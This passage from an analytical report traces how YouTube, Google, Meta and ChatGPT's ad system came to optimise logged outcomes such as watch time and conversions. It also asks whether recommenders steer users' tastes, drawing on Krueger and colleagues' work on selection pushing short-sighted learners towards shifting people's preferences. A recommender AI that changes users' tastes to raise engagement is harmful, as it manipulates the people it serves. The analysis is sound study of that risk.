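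These accounts all come from YouTube or its staff, and Goodrow gave his three years later. The company's evidence is also weaker than it seems, because watch time was bound to rise once YouTube started selecting for it, as views had in 2011. Business Insider reports that average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier, but other changes during that year could have contributed. In its announcement, YouTube treats more watching as a sign that people are happier with what they find, but gives no separate evidence that they were.

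Goodrow may have been sincere in thinking the new metric was better for viewers, but YouTube also had a commercial interest in the change. In its August announcement, YouTube compared its audience with households that watched several hours of television a day, and said that more viewing would bring its partners more revenue. Business Insider makes the same point about YouTube's own revenue, since people who watch for longer see more ads.

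Being able to measure watch time does not easily explain, on its own, why YouTube changed metrics when it did. The comparison with the previous year's average suggests that it had recorded watch time well before March 2012. According to Goodrow, YouTube made the change because people looked at sessions and judged them to be bad. The engineers used that human judgement to choose a new metric, which they then let the software optimise.

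### How a model of clicks can predict minutes

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe how YouTube later built watch time into the model that ranks videos. They started with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance that something happens, here a click. The method works with odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. By giving more weight to clicks that led to longer viewing, they made the same method estimate minutes:

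1. Take N impressions of videos on YouTube, and suppose that k of them led to a click. The rest, N − k, did not.
2. Ordinary logistic regression counts every impression once. Over the whole set, it learns odds of k/(N − k).
3. YouTube instead counts each clicked impression as many times as the minutes that followed, and each unclicked one once. If M is the total number of minutes watched, the odds become M/(N − k).
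4. The average viewing per impression is E = M/N. The learned odds therefore equal E × N/(N − k), which is E/(1 − P), where P = k/N is the click rate.
5. When P is small, 1 − P is close to 1, so the odds are approximately E.

If 1,000 impressions lead to 20 clicks, each followed by five minutes of watching, the true average is 100/1,000, or 0.1 minutes per impression. The learned odds are 100/980, or 0.102. The real model uses information about the user and the video, so its estimate varies with both. It outputs the logarithm of the odds, and YouTube applies an exponential function to get the predicted minutes.

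*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* tests the method on 100,000 simulated impressions. With a click rate of 0.1%, the model's estimate of 0.0582 matched the true average to three significant figures. With a click rate of 50%, the estimate was 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3, as the formula predicts.

This model is still trained only to make accurate predictions. Watch time becomes the objective because YouTube ranks videos by the predicted minutes. It also affects which version of the model is kept, since Covington and colleagues used live tests of click rates and watch time to make the final decision on any change. However, the model predicts the minutes watched from one impression, whereas YouTube had said in 2012 that it cared about the whole viewing session. YouTube later tried reinforcement learning to account for longer-term effects.

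The method fails in a feed that plays videos automatically, as TikTok does, because nobody has to click. Yang, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) say in *SWaT* that watch time has become a central measure on these services partly because autoplay removes the click. Their own method divides a video into time intervals and estimates how much of each the user will watch. If a user is expected to watch 90% of the first 5 seconds, 50% of the next 10 and 20% of the 15 after that, the prediction is 4.5 + 5 + 3 = 12.5 seconds. In a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of daily users, their method increased watch time for the relevant groups of videos.

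Researchers are still refining the measure. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) notes that many objectives in working systems depend on thresholds, such as whether someone watches a given percentage of a video. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) predicts whether people will leave early, finish or watch beyond the end, as well as how many seconds they will watch. These refinements predict what people do in more detail, but they don't measure whether the time was well spent.

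### Putting several predictions into one score

Most large recommenders combine watch time with other predictions. Zhao and colleagues (2019) explain in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* that YouTube might want to recommend videos that people rate highly and share as well as watch, and that these aims sometimes conflict. A firm has to decide how much of one aim to give up for another, as Facebook did when it set the weights in its 2018 formula.

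The following three invented videos come out in a different order under each objective. The last column multiplies the expected minutes by the share of viewers who say that the video was worth their time:

| | Click rate | Minutes per click | Expected minutes per impression | Worth their time | Adjusted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | not needed | at most 0.05 |
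| Video B | 4% | 6 | 0.24 | 70% | 0.168 |
| Video C | 3% | 10 | 0.30 | 20% | 0.06 |

Video A gets the most clicks, perhaps because its title is misleading. Ranking by expected minutes puts C first and A last, which is the kind of correction YouTube wanted in 2012. But 80% of C's viewers don't think it was worth their time, and accounting for that puts B first. Video A stays last even if every viewer approves of it, because it produces so few minutes.

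The firm could instead add the predictions together, with a bonus for each click by someone who will call the video worth their time. B gets 0.028 such clicks per impression (4% × 70%) and C gets 0.006 (3% × 20%), a difference of 0.022. C is ahead by 0.06 minutes before the bonus, so B comes first only if the bonus is more than 0.06/0.022, or about 2.7 minutes per click. The firm can't determine from viewing logs whether the right bonus is one minute or ten. It has to choose a value, or test several and keep the one that does best on another metric.

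The survey answers in the last column resemble the old ratings. YouTube and Facebook both came to use such answers, usually by training a model to predict them, because few people fill in surveys. A viewer's judgement of the video can therefore affect the ranking again, but the firm decides how much weight it gets relative to watch time and clicks.

### Where human judgement lasted

Google Search is the most important exception to the shift from human judgement to logs. It has enormous records of clicks and earns its money from advertising, yet it has continued to pay thousands of people to rate search results according to published guidelines. In 2023, at the trial of the US government's antitrust case against Google, Pandu Nayak, a vice president responsible for search, described how the company uses both clicks and ratings. Raters' scores go into a measure called information satisfaction,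 which engineers use to assess proposed changes. A system called Navboost uses the previous 13 months of clicks from people who made the same query. The court's 2025 decision on remedies also describes ranking models that learn from both search logs and raters' scores.

Google had a reason to emphasise the raters in court, since the government argued that rivals couldn't compete without similar click data. Even so, the record shows that Google paid for human judgements despite having very good logs, and used them to build the system as well as check it.

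A search query makes the raters' job easier. If somebody types "bus fares March", a stranger can check whether a page gives the fares, but can't judge in the same way whether a video about bus drivers is right for a person who has just opened a feed. Google also doesn't need a rating for every page, because a sample of queries is enough to compare two versions of the software. Clicks are a doubtful guide in search too, because people may find the answer on the results page without clicking anything, or open four results and still not find it.

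But YouTube's search box also takes queries, and YouTube began to optimise its search results for watch time in October 2012. YouTube plays the video itself and can log every minute, whereas Google usually sends people to other websites, where it sees less of what happens. That difference would fit the measurability explanation. YouTube can also show more ads to people who watch for longer, while Google earns little from the time they spend on other sites. Although both firms belong to the same parent company, comparing them doesn't separate the two explanations.

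The research that Partnership on AI collected includes a 2019 comparison of two parts of Apple News, one chosen by human editors and the other by an algorithm. Another study describes a news publisher that used its recommender to increase the diversity of what its audience read. Stray and colleagues point out that some news publishers don't run recommenders to make money. These publishers still want the software to be useful by some measure, and at the BBC that measure has in practice largely been engagement.

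Turning editorial judgement into a ranking is hard, even for people who want to do it. The News Quality Initiative brought together journalists and technologists to define better aims for choosing news. It found that in one Des Moines local news feed, 85 of 100 top articles came from four outlets. It called for more variety but did not say how many outlets would be enough. An editor can rely on her own sense of balance to choose a dozen stories for everyone, but someone has to express that balance as a number before software can use it to rank thousands of stories for each reader.

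These cases suggest that human judgement is most likely to stay in use when the judges have a manageable number of things to assess and a standard that doesn't depend on the individual user's taste. It also helps if the organisation has its own reason to care about the standard. A personalised entertainment feed usually meets none of these conditions, which may explain why feeds moved furthest from ratings.

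### Measurability, competition or advertising revenue?

Firms needed logs before they could optimise clicks or minutes. In its DVD business, Netflix was competing with Blockbuster's rental shops and wanted its members to stay, but it couldn't optimise their viewing because it couldn't observe it. Having logs didn't always lead firms to optimise what they recorded, though. GroupLens recorded reading time without using it for predictions, YouTube recorded minutes while it was maximising views, and Google kept its raters despite having logs.

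Advertising revenue was not necessary for the shift either, since Netflix optimised viewing without it, but it could still explain why an advertising firm prefers one logged measure to another. The role of competition is harder to assess because nearly every service has rivals for people's time. Facebook's growth in video came too late to explain YouTube's switch to watch time, but YouTube was already comparing itself with television in 2012.

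Knowing when many firms gained logs and when they changed their objectives would help show whether measurability or competition was the main cause. If it was measurability, firms with different business models should have switched about equally soon after getting the logs. If it was competition, firms should have switched after a rival arrived or grew, even if they had already had the logs for years. The comparison would need to include firms that had logs and didn't switch, which are easy to overlook because they had no dramatic change for reporters to cover.

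Records of launch tests would be more direct evidence, especially tests in which viewing and revenue moved in opposite directions. If a firm repeatedly kept the version with more viewing and less revenue, its choice would be hard to explain by advertising alone, although it might be giving up revenue now to win users from a rival. YouTube accepted fewer views in 2012, but it had reason to expect that longer viewing would bring in more money, so its decision doesn't provide this test.

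Netflix may offer a better comparison because it began selling a cheaper subscription with ads in 2022. It can log viewing time for all members, but an extra hour brings in advertising money only from those on the cheaper plan, not from those who pay to avoid ads. If advertising revenue determines the objective, Netflix should give viewing time more weight when it ranks titles for members who see ads. If being measurable is enough to make viewing time an objective, its weight should be about the same for both groups.

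## How advertising moved from impressions to conversions

Recommender firms seldom publish the outcome they optimise. Ad platforms have to be more open, because each advertiser chooses an outcome from a menu and later gets a bill. Their pricing rules also separate the event an advertiser pays for from the event the software is optimised to produce, though the two are easy to confuse.

### From paying for space to paying for sales

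The first online advertisers paid for space, much as they did in newspapers. Under *cost per mille* (CPM) pricing, a shoe shop pays for every thousand impressions, whoever sees them. *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2024) says this often wasted money on people with no interest in the product. Platforms then developed *cost per click* (CPC), under which the shop pays only when someone clicks, and *cost per action* (CPA), under which it pays only when someone buys. Each change moved some of the risk from the shop to the platform.

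Many platforms now restrict or ban CPA, even though paying only for sales appeals to advertisers. The sale usually happens on the shop's own website, so the platform has to rely on the shop to report it. A shop that makes ten sales and reports five pays for only five.

Platforms discouraged shops from hiding sales by introducing optimised pricing, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Facebook. The shop names a price for a conversion but pays for clicks (oCPC) or impressions (oCPM). Hiding sales no longer reduces what the shop pays for clicks it has already bought, and it makes the platform underestimate how often the shop's visitors buy, so the software bids less on the shop's behalf.

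Zhang and colleagues modeled these incentives mathematically, with one platform and two advertisers. When sales happened away from the platform, CPA earned the platform almost nothing, while oCPC gave advertisers a reason to report accurately. The model leaves out a lot, but Meta's rules fit the explanation. According to Meta's *Cost Per Action Ads*, advertisers can still pay per link click, page like, claimed offer or video view, which Meta can largely count itself. They can no longer pay per app installation, and purchases aren't among the listed options.

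The pricing models compare as follows:

| Model | The advertiser names a price for | The advertiser pays for | The software favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | Impressions | Impressions | Wide delivery |
| CPC | A click | Clicks | People likely to click |
| CPA | A conversion | Conversions | People likely to convert |
| oCPC | A conversion | Clicks | Clicks likely to lead to a conversion |
| oCPM | A conversion | Impressions | Impressions likely to lead to a conversion |

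*Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads*, Meta's instructions for software developers, tells advertisers that "each goal value should be the value you place on an outcome," rather than a bid. Advertisers also set a budget, and Meta's system then bids for every impression, offering more where a conversion is more likely.

The shoe shop was again charged per thousand impressions, as in the earliest days of online advertising, but the software spent the shop's whole budget in pursuit of purchases. The software's objective had become world-directed, although the shop was paying for the showing of ads, which the platform does itself.

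### How the software decides what to bid

If each purchase is worth $30 to a shop and a model predicts a 0.5% chance that an impression will lead to one, the impression is worth 0.005 × $30, or $0.15. An impression with a 0.1% chance is worth $0.03. The model can calculate the 0.5% by multiplying two predictions, such as a 5% chance of a click and a 10% chance that a click leads to a purchase. Under optimized cost per click (oCPC), the shop would pay at most $3 for that click, which is 10% of $30.

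These would be the right bids if the shop had unlimited money. With a fixed budget, the software has to choose which impressions to buy:

maximise Σ pᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

Here pᵢ is the predicted chance that impression i leads to a purchase, cᵢ is its price and B is the budget. The software sets xᵢ to 1 for an impression it buys and 0 for one it doesn't. The usual solution is a bid of the form

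bidᵢ = m × V × pᵢ

where V is the value of a purchase and m is a multiplier, the same for every impression.

This works because many ad platforms use a second-price auction or something close to it, in which the winner pays a price set by the next-best offer. A higher bid can win an impression the software would otherwise lose, but it doesn't change the price of one it would have won anyway. The software therefore wins the impressions whose price per expected purchase, cᵢ/pᵢ, is below m × V, and loses the rest. If it skipped a purchase that cost $16 and bought one that cost $24, it could do better by swapping them.

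In this invented example, the shop has $500 to spend and the market offers three groups of impressions:

| Impressions | Chance of a purchase | Price of each | Expected purchases | Total cost | Cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.5% | $0.08 | 20 | $320 | $16 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | $0.018 | 10 | $180 | $18 |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | $0.12 | 25 | $600 | $24 |

If a purchase is worth $30, every group is worth buying, but together they cost $1,100. A multiplier of 0.7 lowers the software's bid to $21 per expected purchase, which is $0.105 where the chance of a purchase is 0.5% and $0.021 where it is 0.1%. The software wins the groups that cost $16 and $18 a purchase and loses the one that costs $24, so the shop gets 30 purchases for exactly $500. Spending the same $500 on the most expensive group would have got the shop about 21. Nobody knows the day's prices in advance, so the software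 adjusts the multiplier during the day.

An advertiser can also set a target for the average cost of a purchase. The same bidding formula works for this target, with a different multiplier. At a target of $20 and with no limit on total spending, the shop can afford all three groups, because 55 purchases for $1,100 cost $20 each on average. The software has to bid at least $24 per expected purchase to win the most expensive group, but the cheaper purchases bring the average down to $20. If the shop had capped every bid at $20 per expected purchase, it would not have won that group.

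### Recorded purchases and caused purchases

The formula says nothing about which purchases should count. A platform typically records a conversion when someone buys within a set period after clicking on an ad, or in some cases after merely seeing it. That person may have been going to buy anyway. An *incremental conversion* is one that would not have happened without the ad, and the difference can reverse the order of the bids:

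| | Chance of buying with the ad | Chance without it | Bid on recorded sales | Bid on caused sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 5.0% | 4.8% | $1.50 | $0.06 |
| User B | 1.0% | 0.2% | $0.30 | $0.24 |

User A might be a regular customer whose old shoes have worn out. If each impression costs $0.20, showing ads to 1,000 people like A costs the shop $200. Its report will show 50 sales at $4 each, but the ads caused only 2 of them, at $100 each. Showing the ads to 1,000 people like B gives only 10 recorded sales, at $20 each, but the ads caused 8 of those, at $25 each. If each purchase is worth $30 to the shop, it profits only from the ads shown to people like B, but software that bids based on recorded sales will bid more for people like A.

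The best-known evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from eBay. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes how the company stopped buying ads on two search engines for searches that included its own name. It got 99.5% of the lost clicks back through free search results, because people who typed "eBay" were already trying to reach the site.

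They then tested ads for other search terms by switching them off in about 30% of US metropolitan areas for 60 days and comparing sales with the rest of the country. They estimated that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these ads, a return of minus 63%. A statistical analysis of eBay's spending and sales without the experiment had suggested a return of more than 1,600%. The ads did bring in some new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on showing them to frequent customers who bought just as much without them.

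eBay was already famous, so its result doesn't carry over directly to a small shoe shop that few people would find unaided. Comparisons at Facebook cover a much wider range of advertisers. Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, used 15 experiments in which Facebook had withheld ads from a random group of users. They asked whether an analyst without that group could have worked out the effect by comparing people who saw the ads with similar people who didn't. In half of the studies, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three or more.

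*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) tested two statistical methods against 663 ad experiments, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, ads raised the total by 5% in the median experiment, which means that out of 105 purchases by people who saw the ads, 100 would have happened anyway. The better of the two methods estimated a median increase of 24%.

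Optimised delivery is one reason that comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't fails to measure the ad's effect. Facebook's software shows ads to people who are likely to buy, so the two groups differ in ways that also affect whether they buy. As the software gets better at finding likely buyers, more sales are recorded among people who saw the ads, whether or not the ads caused any of those sales.

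Bidding on sales that an ad caused is harder because nobody can log them individually. The shop can see that A saw the ad and bought the shoes, but not whether A would have bought them anyway. A platform has to estimate the difference by withholding ads from some people at random, and detecting a small difference takes very large groups. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm), measuring the effect on people like A would take about 180,000 people in each group. For people like B, it would take about 1,500 in each.

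The platform also has less reason to try, because in the example it receives bids of $1.80 for the two users if the advertiser counts recorded sales and $0.30 if it counts only sales the ads caused. A marketing manager who has told the board that each sale cost $4 may also be reluctant to replace that figure with $100.

In 2025, Meta introduced a setting called incremental attribution. It uses models trained on experiments that withhold ads from some people, and directs an advertiser's budget towards people whose purchases the ads are likely to cause. Meta reported good results from its own tests. The setting shows that a platform can optimise for something closer to what advertisers want, but it came about 13 years after eBay began switching off its ads, and advertisers have to opt in.

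That delay is hard to explain on the benefit view. Advertisers fund the platforms, so their complaints should be the first that platforms address, yet they could lose money for years on a metric that looked excellent. The metric view explains the delay better, since the firms optimised the event they could log and needed special experiments to measure how far it was from the one they wanted. But the firm view would also explain it, because the platforms had a financial interest in recorded sales.

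### Zuckerberg's "business results machine"

Advertisers still had to supply the text and pictures, and many also chose whom to reach. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2025 that he wanted Meta to take over these jobs too. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he described what he called "the ultimate business results machine". A business would state its objective, say how much it would pay for each result and connect its bank account, and Meta would deliver as many results as it could.

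Advertisers used to ask for specific audiences, such as women aged 18 to 28 in a certain city. Zuckerberg said Meta now encourages them to treat such preferences as hints, because its software can probably find interested customers better than they can. Meta could also produce some 4,000 versions of an ad and test which works best, without the business needing to write one.

For the shoe shop, this would remove the editor from the process. The software would choose the ad text for the sales it produces. Whoever reviews ads for false claims would also have thousands of texts to check for one shop.

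In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg said that Meta probably built its measurement tools first, so that it could organise its business around delivering results instead of impressions. Automated targeting followed, and he expected automated ad creation to come next. He was promoting the product, but the order he gives is what one would expect if measurement made the rest possible.

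By late 2026, the bidding part of the plan was in place. But under the developer instructions that Meta updated in June, advertisers can still set their own targeting, and they still create ads and add them to the campaign.

It is harder to find evidence of firms that state only an objective and a price. Meta (2026) reported that in the third quarter it showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each on average. ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reported that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said investment in AI was already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue through greater user engagement, better recommendations and more efficient monetisation. Better predictions of who will buy could produce those figures without advertisers handing over their whole campaigns. A year earlier, according to AdExchanger's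 *Meta’s Q3 Was A Net Win Disguised As A Loss*, Li had said that one improved prediction model raised conversions from app ads by nearly 3%, which is a useful gain but does not come close to replacing the advertiser's part in a campaign.

### The same sequence in ChatGPT

OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in 2026. They appear below the chatbot's answers, and OpenAI says that advertising does not influence the answers. The sequence below therefore concerns the system that selects ads, not the language model that people talk to.

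The ChatGPT ads pilot started in the United States on 9 February, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* (2026). At first, advertisers could pay only by the impression. They paid $60 per thousand and had to commit at least $200,000, according to AdExchanger's *Will OpenAI’s New Measurement Tools And Ads Manager Prove Its Worth*. Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT* explains that charging by the impression was easier to launch because it doesn't require a system for tracking clicks.

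In April, OpenAI began letting some of its test advertisers pay per click, with bids of $3 to $5. It announced the option publicly on 5 May in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), and opened its ad-buying tool to all US businesses at the same time. Asad Awan, who leads the company's work on ads and monetisation, described the click as "the outcome" that advertisers get, in Digiday's *‘Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place’*. But OpenAI had just launched two ways for advertisers to report purchases to it, and said it expected to let them optimise for the outcomes they cared about most.

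Optimisation for conversions came a month later. On 28 May, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Conversion-Optimized Campaigns Coming June 5th* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering early access by email, starting on 5 June. Advertisers had to set up conversion tracking before June to qualify. According to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Geo Exclusions, and Bulk API* (2026), OpenAI then included the feature in a larger set of updates for users of its ad-buying tool, and the trade press reported these updates on 24 July.

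The new campaigns used optimised cost-per-click (oCPC) bidding. In *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, OpenAI tells advertisers to treat the price they enter for a conversion as an input to the optimisation, because it will charge them only for clicks. Meta gives nearly the same explanation for its goal values.

In August, OpenAI added a bidding option that aims for as many clicks or conversions as the budget allows, with no target cost for each. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* says this is the default for eligible new ad groups. PPC Land points out that many of the advertisers who will keep the default are small newcomers with little idea of what a ChatGPT conversion should cost. By November, OpenAI was replacing two kinds of manual bid cap with average cost targets (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets*). In the earlier example, this change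 lets the software buy the $24 purchases for a shop with a $20 target.

OpenAI also changed which conversions count. In August, according to PPC Land, it began reporting purchases by people who had seen an ad without clicking it, but did not use them in bidding. By late October, OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* offered advertisers the option to pay per impression for conversion campaigns. With that option, the software optimised for purchases after views as well as after clicks. OpenAI warned that advertisers who chose to pay per click would get fewer conversions.

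OpenAI reasons that people may see an ad, think about it and buy days later without clicking, and some surely do. But a customer like User A would also buy after only viewing an ad. Counting these purchases will raise the recorded total whether or not the ads cause more sales, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

Advertisers first paid per impression, then per click, and then, for some campaigns, per impression again. The software's objective, however, kept moving away from impressions, first to clicks and then to conversions.

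How much of the advertising had moved by then is harder to determine. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) reports only that payment per click and bidding for outcomes together accounted for the majority of campaigns. It also reports that one online retailer's ads brought in three times what the retailer spent on them. Unless the retailer withheld the ads from some people, that figure has the same weakness as eBay's old estimates. Another example is a little more informative, because a technology partner reported that new customers made up over 80% of the traffic from ChatGPT ads, and new customers were among the people eBay's ads did influence.

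### Did OpenAI need logs, or only an example to copy?

Google sold its first search ads by the impression in 2000, began to auction clicks in 2002 and introduced a tool that bid for conversions in 2007. ChatGPT moved from selling impressions to optimising conversions in about four months, compared with about seven years for Google. This suggests that a firm can now make the change quickly, because the methods, tracking code and customers already exist.

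It is less clear that ChatGPT should count as a second instance of the pattern, because OpenAI may have copied existing ad systems. A firm that copies a finished design is much weaker evidence that something general pushes firms toward outcome objectives than one that arrives at them independently. OpenAI's ads chief, David Dugan, had helped build Meta's advertising business. Digiday found that an early build of the ad-buying tool already had a label for payment per click. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Ads adds conversion bidding, geo exclusions and bulk campaign tools* says that many of the July additions mirrored features of Google's and Meta's systems, and presents the release as bringing ChatGPT closer to what advertisers expect.

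Copying rivals explains well why OpenAI adopted conversion bidding, but not why it sold impressions and clicks first. If it had only wanted to match its rivals, it could have planned to launch with conversion bidding, which both had offered for years. Instead, the timing of each step fairly closely followed what OpenAI could measure. It sold impressions while it lacked a way to track results, added clicks when it could count and price them, and opened conversion bidding first to advertisers whose tracking already worked. An agency executive told Digiday that OpenAI had steered clients towards brand-awareness ads because the pilot had no way to record conversions.

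Much of the pressure came from advertisers. Most online ad spending comes from those who want a direct response, and Digiday reports that they prefer paying for clicks to paying for impressions. The price of a thousand ChatGPT impressions had also fallen from $60 to as little as $25 within ten weeks. OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), and it was unlikely to reach those targets without the largest group of buyers. Those buyers could compare ChatGPT with Google and Meta and move their spending back if ChatGPT did worse.

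Zhang and colleagues' model gives some support to this account. oCPC attracts advertisers who have good alternatives, because it gives them more for their money, while a platform whose advertisers have nowhere better to go may earn more by selling clicks. Competition would then be part of the reason platforms optimise for conversions, and measurement would make it possible. The two can't be separated in ChatGPT's case, because it entered a market with strong rivals and began measuring conversions within the same few months. A platform with good sales records and captive advertisers would be a better test.

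## Whether these systems steer people or only rank items

A platform that sells watch time or conversions aims for an outcome in the world, but it is less clear whether its software does too. On the firm view, only the managers pursue that outcome. On the metric view, strongly optimised software also picks items for their effects on people. Russell claims that these include effects on what people will want later. To decide between these views, we need a way to tell whether a system picks items because of their effects.

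### A test for steering

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent on this definition, because it would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

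The answer can depend on what counts as part of the system. If someone altered a heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it fails the test for agency. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which no longer adapts.

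The effect in question for recommenders is a change in what people want later, so the test can go like this:

1. Take an item that changes people's later tastes.
2. Suppose that it did not change them, but that it got just as much engagement when people first saw it.
3. Let the system go through its usual training and selection under these conditions.
4. If it now shows the item less often, it was showing the item partly because of the effect on taste.

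A system that passes this test *steers* people, in the sense used here, whether or not it understands what it is doing. The test holds immediate engagement fixed because any system that predicts clicks will adapt when the clicks change.

### One user, two items and three loops

Suppose a service shows a user one item in each of two sessions. Item X earns 0.5 units of engagement every time. Item Y earns 0.4 the first time, but it changes the user's taste, so it earns 0.8 the next time. Let r₁ be the reward from the current session, r₂ the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

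| | Myopic rule | Long-run rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the item with the highest expected | r₁ | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … |
| Item X, two sessions, γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Item Y, two sessions, γ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Choice | X | Y |

A myopic ranker picks X and earns 1.0 over the two sessions, while a system that plans ahead picks Y and earns 1.2. Y still earns more when the second session is discounted, as long as the discount factor γ is above one third.

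A recommender can respond to rewards like these through three loops, which run at different speeds. The fastest chooses an item for a single request. A myopic ranker would choose X whether or not Y changed the user's taste, so it doesn't steer. It can still do harm by changing people's tastes accidentally. If Y earned 0.55 in the first session, the myopic ranker would show it, and the user's taste would change just as much as if the ranker had steered it. Carroll and colleagues (2021) warn in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* that myopic systems can cause systematic and undesirable shifts in preferences.

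Training on long-run reward is slower and gives a different result. If Y had no effect on taste, the best total that starts with Y would be 0.9, because the service could switch to X in the second session. A planner trained under those conditions would show X both times. Its training process therefore steers people, even though the policy stops adapting once training ends.

Launch tests are the slowest loop. Suppose both versions in a test are myopic. Version A predicts correctly and shows X. Version B makes an ordinary prediction error, overestimating Y's immediate reward at 0.55, and shows Y. The firm measures engagement over two sessions, gets 1.0 for version A and 1.2 for version B, and keeps B. If Y had no effect on taste, version B would have earned only 0.8 and the firm would have kept A. The process as a whole therefore meets the test for steering, although no model in it plans. If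 the firm had stopped the test after one session, it would have kept A, so this loop can select only for effects that appear before the launch test ends.

*KuaiFormer* (2024) gives an example of the loop in practice. It describes a week-long test of a new model for finding candidate videos on the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, covering 10% of users in each of three parts of the service. Watch time, which the paper treats as the most critical metric, rose by between 0.13% and 0.41%. If the model had changed any users' tastes early in the week, their extra viewing later in the week would have counted in its favour. There is no sign that this happened, but a test of total watch time could not have distinguished it from better matching of videos to existing tastes.

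Firms use the same loop to set the weights in a ranking score. On the platform that *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) studies, staff tuned the weights by hand over several rounds and used online experiments to choose which ones to keep. The paper calls this inefficient and costly because so many combinations are possible, and proposes learning the weights automatically.

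### Adding selection to short-sighted learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether selection can have this effect on learners meant to consider only their immediate reward. In one experiment, a program repeatedly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting added 0.5 to its reward in the current round but subtracted 1 in the next. A program that always defected would average −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperated would average 0. Because γ, the weight on future rewards, was set to zero, the programs should have learned to defect.

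With this training alone, they almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of programs from the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for more later, as a planner does when it picks Y. A large population is more likely to include a few programs that happen to cooperate, which selection then copies.

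Cooperation didn't always require selection. In three of five runs without selection, again with γ at zero, the standard Q-learning algorithm cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so most of its cooperation came right after a round in which it had also cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore learned to associate cooperation with high rewards, though it gave no weight to the future.

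The same could happen when engineers retrain a recommender on its own logs. Under version B in the example above, each user sees Y twice, so Y's average reward in the logs is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for X. A myopic model that couldn't distinguish users who had already changed would learn from these logs to rank Y above X. Real recommenders have detailed user histories, which should make this mistake less common.

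Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing a kind of article increased people's interest in it, and where people came less often if they disliked the top article. Recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those trained with selection changed interests more if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below. The researchers built changing interests into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can increase such changes, but not that real readers behave this way.

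A firm's launch tests also apply much weaker selection than population-based training, because the firm compares far fewer versions and engineers have usually designed each one to improve something specific. Krueger and colleagues found more cooperation in larger populations and with more frequent selection, so a firm that runs a few dozen tests a year has less reason to expect steering than one that automates thousands.

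They tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that they don't benefit from their own earlier actions. A launch test normally keeps each user on one version. If the firm in the example randomly reassigned its users between sessions, half of each version's users would start the second session with changed tastes. Version A would show Y to these users, since they already prefer it, and would average 1.15 over the two sessions (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.25). Version B would average 1.0 (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2), so the firm would keep A. In the researchers' simple experiments, context swapping removed most of the unwanted behaviour, but it did not work well on the simulated news site.

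### Reinforcement learning in working recommenders

Some platforms have trained recommenders directly on later rewards. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one at YouTube that chooses among millions of videos. It uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes a choice more likely the more reward follows it. YouTube trained the system on logs from earlier recommenders, so it had to correct for how their choices differed from the new system's.

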